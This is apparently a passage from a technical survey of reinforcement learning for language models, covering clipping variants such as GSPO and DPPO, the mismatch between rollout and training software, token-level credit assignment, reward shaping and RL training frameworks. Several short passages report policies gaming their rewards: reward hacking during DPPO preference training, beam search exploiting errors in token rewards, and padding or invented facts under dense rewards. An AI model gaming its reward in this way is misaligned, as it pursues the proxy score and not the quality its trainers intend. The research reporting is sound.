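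The change is small. A token with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one round instead of 0.012, and can reach 0.5 in 16 rounds instead of 22. The policy's entropy stayed higher, as intended, but the effect on accuracy is less clear. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a school competition with 30 problems. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Ignoring answers cut off by the length limit raised the score to 36%, adding the higher clipping limit raised it to 38%, and three further changes raised it to 50%. The gain from the higher clipping limit could be chance, because two percentage points is less than one problem and the team reports only one score for each setting.

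Qi and colleagues tested removing the upper and lower limits, separately and together, on a smaller Qwen model, but only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both worked best. The ByteDance team therefore seem right that loosening only the lower limit is dangerous, but keeping it strict may slow learning more than they assumed.

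### One ratio for the whole text

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, drop token ratios altogether. Their method, GSPO, keeps GRPO's advantages but computes one ratio for each answer:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \rho_{i,t}\right).$$

Here |y<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in the answer, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The objective clips this mean:

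$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right],$$

where G is the number of answers in the group. An average over a long answer moves very little, so the limits are much tighter, at 0.9997 and 1.0004.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does. They also argue that a token's ratio comes from a single sample, so it adds noise instead of correcting for the change in policy. Token ratios are noisy, but the ratio for a whole answer also comes from a single sample. And taking the root removes nearly all of the correction. If a 1,000-token answer becomes twice as likely, its true importance weight is 2, but s is only 1.0007. GSPO is therefore close to a plain policy-gradient update that skips any answer whose probability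 has already moved too far in the direction the advantage favours.

It also doesn't remove the unequal treatment of tokens. Suppose one token's probability in a 1,000-token answer rises from 0.001 to 0.002 and nothing else changes. The ratio of 1.0007 is over the limit, so with a positive advantage the whole answer drops out of the update. If one token's probability instead falls from 0.95 to 0.77, the ratio is 0.9998, which is still allowed. An extreme token no longer gets a huge weight of its own, but it can still determine whether the whole answer is included in the update. This may explain why commentators disagree about outliers. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) says the averaging damps them, while *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) warns that extreme tokens may still dominate.

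Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using mathematics and programming tests. With the same computation and number of prompts, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and better test results, although the paper shows these only as curves, without final scores. GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did. It therefore learned faster from fewer tokens, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that GRPO's token-level updates are noisy.

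The model's design probably contributed to the difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts it used for the same text changed, so token ratios fluctuated. GRPO needed a workaround that records the old choice of experts and reuses it when computing the ratios. GSPO trained stably without this workaround, which saves memory and communication. A model without experts would not have this problem, so GSPO's advantage may be smaller for such models.

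### Limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues go back to limiting the divergence itself. Their method, DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), maximises the sum of M<sub>t</sub>ρ<sub>t</sub>Â<sub>t</sub> over the tokens, where

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_t > \delta \text{ and } (\hat{A}_t > 0,\ \rho_t > 1 \ \text{ or }\ \hat{A}_t < 0,\ \rho_t < 1) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

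D<sub>t</sub> is the divergence at that step and δ is the limit. As in PPO, the limit never blocks an update that moves the probability back towards its old value.

Computing the full divergence requires the old probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step. A 1,000-token answer from a model with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50 million of them. Qi and colleagues avoid storing these by treating the vocabulary as two options, the token that the policy wrote and everything else. The total variation divergence then becomes

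$$D_t = \big|\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big|,$$

which needs only the two probabilities that PPO already uses. A version based on the KL divergence needs the same two numbers.

The table applies the rules to four changes. The advantage is positive for each increase and negative for each decrease. "Stop" means the rule blocks any further push in the same direction.

| Change | Ratio | Ratio limits 0.8–1.2 | Total variation, δ = 0.15 | Total variation, δ = 0.2 | KL, δ = 0.05 |
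|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 2.00 | stop | continue | continue | continue |
| 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.50 | stop | continue | continue | continue |
| 0.30 to 0.46 | 1.53 | stop | stop | continue | stop |
| 0.95 to 0.77 | 0.81 | continue | stop | continue | stop |

The two-option version never overestimates the true divergence, but it can miss a change, such as two other tokens swapping probabilities while the written token stays at 0.30. Qi and colleagues therefore also tried a version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens and the written one separately and groups the rest. In one run, the top 20 held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so this version misses very little. It performed about the same as the two-option version.

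In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems, in five different set-ups. In all five, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper limit and finished with higher scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. GRPO collapsed in one set-up, and CISPO, which never blocks a token's update, collapsed in another. The results are again curves, without a table of final scores.

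It is less clear that DPPO works for the reason Qi and colleagues give, which is that ratio limits are too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. In four of the five set-ups, the total variation version used δ = 0.2, which lets a token's probability fall by up to 0.2. PPO's lower limit lets a token lose at most 20% of its own probability, which is never more than 0.2, so DPPO is never stricter about decreases at this setting. Its advantage in those set-ups must come almost entirely from giving less likely tokens more freedom. The KL version, which also beat GRPO, does restrict common tokens more tightly than PPO, allowing a fall from 0.95 only to about 0.85.

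Large falls in a token's probability can damage training. In a smaller experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Training with no limits collapsed. They prevented the collapse by blocking only the updates to tokens in bad answers whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which were never more than about 0.5% of all updates. This is good evidence for some limit, but PPO's ordinary lower limit would block the same updates.

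The theory doesn't determine the size of the limit either. Qi and colleagues prove that an update improves the expected reward by at least its estimated gain minus 2ξT(T − 1)D², where ξ is the largest possible reward, T is the length of the answer and D is the largest divergence at any step. With a maximum reward of 1 and 500 tokens, D would have to stay below about 0.00045 to keep the subtracted term under 0.1. They also prove a bound based on the average divergence, which is better suited to long answers, but the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2 are still based on what worked in practice.

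### When two programs disagree about the same token

All these limits assume an accurate value for each token's probability at the time the policy generated it. This assumption has become less certain because systems now usually generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load identical parameters.

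The cause is rounding. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, keeps so few digits that the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In this format, adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, but adding the two 0.003s together first and then adding the result to 1 gives 1.0078. The generating program produces one token at a time, while the training program processes the whole text at once, and the two may also split the work across chips differently. They therefore do the same sums in different orders, and the differences build up. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert.

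Because of the softmax, a difference between the two programs' logits changes the probability ratio most for rare tokens. Suppose the logits for a token differ by 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers around 20. If the token has a probability of 0.001, the ratio between the programs is 1.13, which uses up most of PPO's 20% allowance before any training. If the token has a probability of 0.95, the ratio is only 1.006, because the token already has nearly all the probability. Qi and colleagues measured the same pattern on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with ratios varying wildly for rare tokens while the absolute differences stayed small.

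Many systems hide the problem by recomputing the old probabilities with the training program. The ratios then start at exactly 1, but the text still came from a slightly different distribution, so the gradient is biased. Yao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each token's update by a second, truncated ratio:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{generate}}(a_t \mid s_t)},\ C\right).$$

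Both programs compute the token's probability with the parameters used to generate the text. If the training program gives a token 0.002 and the generating program gave it 0.001, the token counts double, because the generating program produces it half as often as the training program would. Without the cap C, a token with probability 0.5 in the training program and 0.001 in the generating program would count 500 times and could dominate the batch. The cap prevents this but introduces some bias.

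Yao and colleagues report better results with the correction on Qwen2.5-32B. Their later paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, found that the correction stabilised training even when the generating program used heavily rounded parameters to save time. In Qi and colleagues' test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, methods with a cap of 3 collapsed sooner than the same methods without one. They suspect that the cap mostly weakens updates for rare tokens.

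These results are compatible, because Yao and colleagues compared a capped correction with no correction, while Qi and colleagues compared it with an uncapped one. Qi and colleagues still used a cap of 5 in their large runs. They also found that limits prevented collapse when based on the generating program's probabilities but not when based on recomputed ones. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about a quarter.

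A more direct solution is to round less. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched from BF16 to FP16, an older 16-bit format that is eight times as precise but covers a much smaller range of numbers. Because of the smaller range, the loss has to be scaled up so that small gradients don't become zero, which standard training software can do automatically. They report faster and more stable training with several algorithms, including GRPO and GSPO. Before this training, one model scored about the same on AIME 2024 in both formats (29.9% with BF16 and 30.9% with FP16), so the benefit seems to come from better updates.

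Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO needs no such correction because errors in individual tokens largely average out over an answer, but they don't test this intuition. Training software now normally includes corrections, and verl's *Rollout Correction* feature covers any difference between the policy that generated the text and the one being trained.

### Tests with preference rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answer. The ByteDance team write that their method should transfer easily to other tasks, but they tested it only on mathematics. Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO only on mathematics and code.

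DPPO is the exception. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B on two preference datasets, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. DPPO's reward rose faster than GRPO's and finished higher on both. In another run, they tested Qwen3 4B on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The table gives the results after 150 steps.

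| Model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

DPPO had also earned a much higher reward by then, 51.3 compared with GRPO's 36.7. GRPO was still below DPPO's earlier score at step 450, with a reward of 45.2. DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3 by that step, but AlpacaEval scores fell over the same period, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. A looser limit on rare tokens lets the policy learn good wording faster, and presumably also wording that the reward model overrates.

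The case for using the other methods in preference training rests on inference. Ratio limits affect rare tokens the same way whatever the reward is, and rounding errors don't depend on the reward either. The size of these effects is harder to predict because preference training often uses shorter answers and a penalty for drift. Ahmadian and colleagues turned off clipping in preference training without hurting performance. None of these limits has any effect if there is only one update per batch and both programs compute the same probabilities.

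## Assigning credit to individual tokens

Suppose a policy writes a 200-token answer that is good except for one false 12-token clause, which lowers its score. If the answer's advantage is −0.5, GRPO applies −0.5 to all 200 tokens, including the 188 (94%) that had nothing wrong with them. As with "very bad" in the soup example, these misplaced penalties average out only over many answers. Limiting how far each token's probability can move doesn't solve this, because it controls the size of an update without identifying which tokens were at fault.

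### One action or two hundred

The simplest view treats the whole answer as a single action. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update for an answer with reward R is

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The per-token view treats each token as an action with its own return, which is the sum of the rewards from that token on:

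$$\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, every G<sub>t</sub> equals R and the two updates are identical. Treating each token as an action therefore does not by itself give different tokens different credit.

The updates differ when some rewards arrive before the end of the answer, as PPO's penalty for drift does. The single-action update then credits each token with rewards that came before it, which add noise but don't change the average update, because the token cannot have affected them. A discount below 1 does change the average, and so does generalized advantage estimation when λ is below 1 and the value network makes mistakes. Clipping also makes the updates differ, because clipping one ratio for the whole answer blocks different updates than clipping a separate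 ratio for each token.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that in standard practice the reward model learns from comparisons of whole answers, but PPO then estimates values and updates the policy token by token. Telling good tokens from bad ones requires either better predictions of the final score from partial text or rewards that arrive before the answer ends.

### Values from fresh continuations

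PPO's value network predicts the final score from a partial text, but its predictions can be badly wrong. VinePPO (2024) instead has the policy finish the partial text several times and averages the scores. This estimate is noisy but, unlike the value network's, has no systematic error.

In a made-up example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the policy answers "The capital is Sydney.", which is five tokens including the full stop. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The program generates ten continuations from the prompt, six of them correct, and ten more after each token except the last. Each token's advantage is the change in value it caused.

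| Token | Correct continuations afterwards | Advantage from continuations | Advantage, whole answer as one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 7 of 10 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| capital | 5 of 10 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| is | 6 of 10 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Sydney | 0 of 10 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| . | finished, reward 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

The method assigns nearly all the blame to "Sydney". The small advantages for the harmless words are noise, because the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.22. Reducing this error to 0.05 would take about 190 continuations at each position.

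The main drawback is the amount of text the model must generate. Sampling ten continuations from every position in a 200-token answer takes about 200,000 tokens. Sampling them only at the start of each 20-token sentence takes about 11,000, which is still 55 times the length of the answer.

Continuations can also supply labels for a reward model that scores each step of a solution. Yang and colleagues cite work that replaced human step labels this way, and a later study that found the resulting labels were often worse than human ones. One likely reason is that continuations measure how the text will probably end, not whether it is right so far. If the policy usually corrects a certain mistake, that mistake will hardly lower the estimated value.

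### Grouping tokens into larger actions

MA-RLHF (2024) treats a group of tokens as one action, often called a macro action. The group's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and all its tokens share one advantage. The method is equivalent to the per-token view when each group has one token, and to the single-action view when one group spans the whole answer.

Grouping tokens reduces the number of actions between a choice and its reward. With λ = 0.95, the residual at the end of a 200-token answer has a weight of 0.95<sup>199</sup>, or about 0.004%, in the advantage of the first token. With groups of ten tokens, there are 20 actions and the weight is 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or 38%. The advantages of the first tokens then depend much less on the value network's predictions.

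When λ = 1, every token already receives the full final reward, so grouping tokens changes only the baseline and, if the program clips one ratio per group, the clipping. All tokens in a group get the same advantage, even if the group contains both the false clause and a correct one.

### Human labels on parts of an answer

People can also say which part of an answer is wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark errors in answers to factual questions, using passages that contained the relevant information. They trained three reward models on the marks. One judges whether each sub-sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, another whether each sentence is factually wrong or unverifiable, and the last scores the whole answer for completeness. The reward for token t is

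$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where T<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup> is the last token of the jth segment that reward model k judges, and w<sub>k</sub> is that model's weight. The relevance and factuality models give +1 for a clean segment and −1 for one with an error. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

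The policy was a T5 model first trained on 1,000 example answers, and the feedback covered another 2,800 questions. The same annotators also ranked four answers to each question to train a single reward model for comparison. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, the policy trained with detailed rewards made fewer errors of each kind than the one trained with a single preference reward. Annotators preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions.

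This comparison changes two things, because the detailed feedback gives both the location and the type of each error. The single reward model was also very weak. It predicted human preferences with 57.2% accuracy, while the completeness model reached 70.9% on its own comparisons. Some of the benefit probably came from asking annotators narrower questions, on which they also agreed more often.

A separate experiment isolates the effect of reward timing. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and an existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward either once at the end or after every sentence. The reward after each sentence was the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. The table shows averages over three runs. The toxicity score for each prompt is the highest among four continuations.

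| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

With the same classifier, the sentence reward removed about 80% more toxicity and kept the text nearly as natural as before. This is the clearest evidence that the timing of a reward matters, although the texts were at most 48 tokens long.

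Researchers call such rewards dense because they arrive throughout the text. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "dense" for a reward that grades whole answers on a finer scale than pass or fail. Rewards varied within 44% of the paper's GRPO groups with the graded reward and 6.5% with the pass-or-fail one. More prompts therefore provided a learning signal, but every token in an answer still had the same advantage.

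### New noise and new ways to cheat

A dense reward can be wrong in more places. Wu and colleagues' relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, so in an answer with ten sub-sentences, about three would get the wrong reward.

It can also encourage padding, because every clean sentence adds to the total reward. With the weights above, a one-clause sentence that is true but irrelevant could earn 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, average length rose from 102 to 179 and the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts.

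The usual reply is that some dense rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Andrew Ng and others proved this in 1999 for a method called potential-based reward shaping, and *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) applies the result to reasoning in language models. Choose any function Φ of the text so far, called a potential, and replace each reward with

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

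Over a whole answer, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total reward becomes R + Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero for every finished text, the rewards of all answers to a prompt change by the same constant. The ranking of the answers and the best policy therefore stay the same, with or without a penalty for drift.

Φ may depend only on the text so far, and it must have the same value for all finished texts. With a discount γ, the added term must be γΦ(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>t</sub>). The toxicity reward satisfies these conditions if there is no discount, with Φ equal to minus the toxicity of the text so far and zero at the end. The two runs in the table therefore had the same objective, and the sentence reward must have helped the policy get closer to it. The question-answering rewards don't satisfy the conditions because their totals depend on the number of segments.

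The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, not the one that training reaches. With no discount, the shaped return from token t is R − Φ(s<sub>t</sub>), so the potential acts as a baseline. It leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, but it can reduce noise if it predicts the score well and increase noise if it predicts badly. Methods that add up an answer's rewards before comparing answers, as GRPO normally does, don't get this noise reduction, because the shaping rewards add up to the same constant for every answer to a prompt and cancel in the comparison.

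To credit "Sydney" alone for the change in value it caused, training has to ignore later changes, which in PPO means using a low λ. Errors in the predicted values then bias the update. Shaping therefore sharpens credit only as far as those predictions are accurate. It is safe because it adds no new information about which answers are good. A factuality reward does add such information, which is also why the policy can exploit it.

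### Token rewards from a DPO-trained model

Annotating spans is slow, but a model trained with DPO on ordinary preference pairs already provides a number for every token. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is a sum over its tokens, and each token contributes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

It isn't obvious that these pieces mean anything, because DPO learns only from comparisons of whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues show that they do at the optimum. The best policy under the drift penalty is the reference model reweighted by e<sup>R/β</sup>. Define the value of a partial text as

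$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big],$$

where the average covers the reference model's continuations. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of a token by the average of e<sup>R/β</sup> after it, divided by the average before it. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

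with V\* set to zero once the text has ended. This is reward shaping with V\* as the potential.

In the soup example with β = 1, V\* is 0.364 after the prompt and 0.416 after "very". The token reward for "very" is 0.416 − 0.364 = +0.052, whichever word follows. "Good" then gets 1 − 0.416 = +0.584 and "bad" gets −0.416, so in "very bad" only "bad" is penalized.

A real DPO policy only approximates the optimum. Its gradient gives every token of the chosen answer the same weight, so the policy can learn which words matter only by comparing many pairs. To test whether it does, Rafailov and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raised the salary from 38,000 to 250,000, and changed the entry-level position to a management one. The model's token rewards identified both errors and changed little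 elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is a hand-picked example with no accuracy figure.

They also tested the token rewards with beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts and extends each of them. According to the theory, searching for text that is probable under the DPO policy amounts to searching for text with a high reward. With five beams, the summaries' win rate against human-preferred ones, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, evidently because the search exploited errors in the token rewards.

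### Using those rewards in PPO

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) trained a policy with DPO, then used its log-ratios as token rewards in PPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. It matched PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO soon stopped improving.

It is less clear why RTO should also beat DPO, as they report. Suppose PPO's only rewards are the DPO log-ratios with weight β, and the drift penalty has weight β′. The formula for the best policy then gives

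$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}.$$

If the weights β and β′ are equal, the best policy is the DPO policy, and PPO would at best recover the policy that supplied its rewards. If β′ is half of β, the best policy doubles the change that DPO made to every log-probability. The token rewards alone therefore can't explain an improvement over DPO, which must come from a different penalty, an additional reward, or PPO stopping at a policy better than its theoretical optimum.

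The comparison with PPO has a similar difficulty because RTO changes both the timing and the source of the reward. The source matters because DPO's implicit reward can rank whole answers differently from an ordinary reward model. Giving PPO the sum of the DPO log-ratios at the end of each answer would isolate the effect of timing.

Zeng and others (2024) train directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, but formulate the method at the token level. Zhong and colleagues report that RTO did better than this method. Splitting the ordinary DPO loss into tokens leaves it unchanged, so a token-level version has to add something that varies by position, such as a measure of drift at each step.

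### Reward models that predict their own final score

While ordinary reward-model training uses only the output at the last token, Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains every output to predict the final score. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two terms to the usual loss for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + 0.1\sum_{k<K} (r_k - \bar r_{k+1})^2 + 0.01\sum_{k<K} (r_k - \bar r_K)^2,$$

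where L<sub>BT</sub> is the loss on preference pairs, r<sub>k</sub> is the output at token k and K is the last token. The bars mark targets that the program holds fixed when computing the gradient. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so both terms push each output towards the expected final score. PPO trains its value network with the same kinds of target.

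Nikulkov tested the models on held-out preference pairs, giving them either whole answers or only the first half of each answer.

| Base model | Standard, half | TCRM, half | Standard, whole | TCRM, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The larger models could often predict from the first half of each answer which one people would prefer, and accuracy on whole answers hardly changed. In one example, a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, and the predicted score dropped sharply at that token.

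Finding errors in general is harder. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a version trained on mathematics scored 44.9 and the version trained on general preferences scored 23.7. The best earlier method using only final-answer labels scored 43.2, and a much larger model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3.

In PPO, one TCRM model can serve as both the reward model and the value network. With Llama 3.1 8B, keeping it frozen reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, and the policy earned similar scores from a separate reward model. Another variant, which used a small set of extra weights to adapt the values during training, saved as much memory but took 2% longer per step. Gemini 3 Pro preferred that variant's answers 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's 34.3%.

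That is a useful saving, but it doesn't show that better token values produce a better policy. These runs used λ = 1, where the values serve only as a baseline, so one would expect similar quality. A lower λ would have tested whether TCRM's predictions are accurate enough for assigning credit to tokens. Nikulkov leaves using TCRM's outputs as token rewards to future work and suggests that they may need to be summed over sentences or steps to reduce noise. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that nearly all methods for training language models still credit tokens with the full return from the finished answer.

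## Toolkits: from RL4LMs to the frameworks in use in 2026

Changing how credit is assigned to tokens, or how far their probabilities can move, requires changing the training code. In 2022, little open-source code existed for this. Ramamurthy and colleagues built RL4LMs on Hugging Face's library of language models and stable-baselines3, a library of standard reinforcement learning algorithms. This design worked for models with a few hundred million parameters, but later frameworks had to handle problems that barely arise at that size.

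### The parts of RL4LMs

A run starts with a data pool of prompts, each with one or more reference texts. The text environment turns every prompt into an episode, through the same interface used to train programs to play video games. It takes each token from the policy and returns the new state and the reward. Several copies of the environment run at once in separate processes.

The environment calls the reward function after every token. The function receives the text before and after the new token, the token itself, the reference texts, and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Most reward functions return zero until the episode ends, but a user can also reward single words or sentences. Writing a new reward function takes about a dozen lines of Python. The toolkit includes two toy rewards for quick tests, one for writing numbers in increasing order and one for writing dates.

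RL4LMs has four algorithms, all adapted from stable-baselines3: PPO, NLPO, TRPO (PPO's predecessor) and A2C (an older method that also uses a value network but has no clipping). Adding a fifth requires writing only its update step, because shared code collects the rollouts and rewards.

The policy class combines the language model with its value network. One version is for decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which continue a prompt, and another is for encoder–decoder models such as T5, which read the whole input before writing. NLPO has a variant of each version that applies the action mask. Users choose an option for each part in a configuration file, so they can swap ROUGE for METEOR by editing a few lines.

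### One configuration from start to finish

The project's README, reproduced in full on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, describes a configuration that trains T5-base to summarise news. It uses CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with reference summaries. The program puts "Summarize: " before each article and keeps at most 512 tokens of the prompt.

Ten environments run in parallel. For each article, T5-base writes a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, sampling each token from the 50 most probable. The reward is ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. The drift penalty's coefficient, β, starts at 0.001 and is adjusted to bring the divergence towards 0.2.

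Each of the ten environments contributes 512 tokens per round, for a total of 5,120 tokens, or between 51 and 102 summaries. PPO goes over these tokens five times in batches of 64, which makes 400 updates per round. After 100 rounds, the policy has written between about 5,000 and 10,000 summaries and received 40,000 updates. Huang and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's work made far fewer updates relative to the amount of text, only four for every 512 summaries.

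Every ten rounds, the program scores the policy on validation articles with ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU, BERTScore, and measures of variety. A user can then see whether training improves the other scores or only ROUGE-1, which is the reward.

The configuration contradicts the team's own advice to sample the same way in training and evaluation. The policy samples from the 50 most probable tokens at the default temperature of 1 during training, but from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 0.7 during evaluation.

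RL4LMs did not develop much further. The last dated update in the README, from November 2022, added a dialogue task and support for spreading data across GPUs. As of October 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed the latest push to the repository as 1 March 2024. The online documentation has a to-do note about a page on algorithms that doesn't display.

### Why larger models needed another design

With common settings, a model in training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, and a frozen model takes 2. T5-base has 220 million parameters. When ROUGE is the reward, no reward model is needed, and the policy, value network and reference model take about 7.5 GB, which fits on one ordinary GPU. PPO with four models of 70 billion parameters each takes about 2,500 GB, not counting memory for the texts themselves, while an Nvidia A100 has at most 80 GB.

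Generation is also slow. It took 80% of the training time when Hu and colleagues profiled PPO with Llama 2 7B. The policy generates one token at a time, and each step reads all the model's weights from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic. Generating many answers at once lets them share each read, but keeping four models on the same GPUs leaves little memory for a large batch.

Answers also vary in length, and the usual procedure waits for the longest one in the batch. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured GPU utilisation below 40% during generation on three types of GPU.

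Training has different needs from generation. It processes whole texts at once, does far more arithmetic per memory read, and has to store gradients and optimiser state. Developers therefore use separate software for each. For generation, vLLM and SGLang manage memory for many unfinished answers and can start a new answer as soon as another ends. For training, DeepSpeed, FSDP and Megatron split the training state across GPUs. A framework that combines the two has to copy the new weights to the generation software after each update.

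### Where the models go

DeepSpeed-Chat, from Microsoft, keeps all four models on the same GPUs and switches the policy between a generation mode and a training mode. OpenRLHF can give each model its own GPUs and generates with vLLM. Hu and colleagues timed both on 1,024 prompts, using 16 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter models and 32 for the 70-billion-parameter ones. The table gives the times in seconds.

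| Stage | DeepSpeed-Chat, 7B | OpenRLHF, 7B | DeepSpeed-Chat, 70B | OpenRLHF, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 590 | 263 | 3,473 | 2,253 |
| Moving weights | 66 | 4 | 1,158 | 112 |
| Scoring | 74 | 33 | 2,013 | 323 |
| Training | 126 | 171 | 3,763 | 1,801 |
| Total | 855 | 471 | 10,407 | 4,489 |

With 7B models, OpenRLHF was slower at training because only eight of its 16 GPUs held models being trained, but its faster generation more than made up for this. With 70B models, it was faster at everything, which Hu and colleagues attribute partly to splitting the models less and moving fewer weights in and out of GPU memory.

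The stage times add up exactly to the total, so no stages overlapped, and the GPUs holding one model sat idle while another ran. verl, which ByteDance maintains, can avoid this by running both jobs on the same GPUs and rearranging the weights in between. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rearrangement and an automatic method for assigning models to devices.

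The table compares the main frameworks. Most have options, so it shows the common arrangements.

| Framework | Where the models sit | What generates the text | Must generation wait for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Usually the same GPUs | PyTorch, or vLLM as an option | Normally |
| trlX | The same GPUs | The training software | Yes |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | The same GPUs | A built-in generation mode | Yes |
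| OpenRLHF | Separate or shared GPUs | vLLM | Optional |
| NeMo RL | Separate or shared GPUs | Usually vLLM | Optional |
| verl | Separate or shared GPUs | vLLM or SGLang | Optional |
| AReaL | Separate GPUs | SGLang or vLLM | No |

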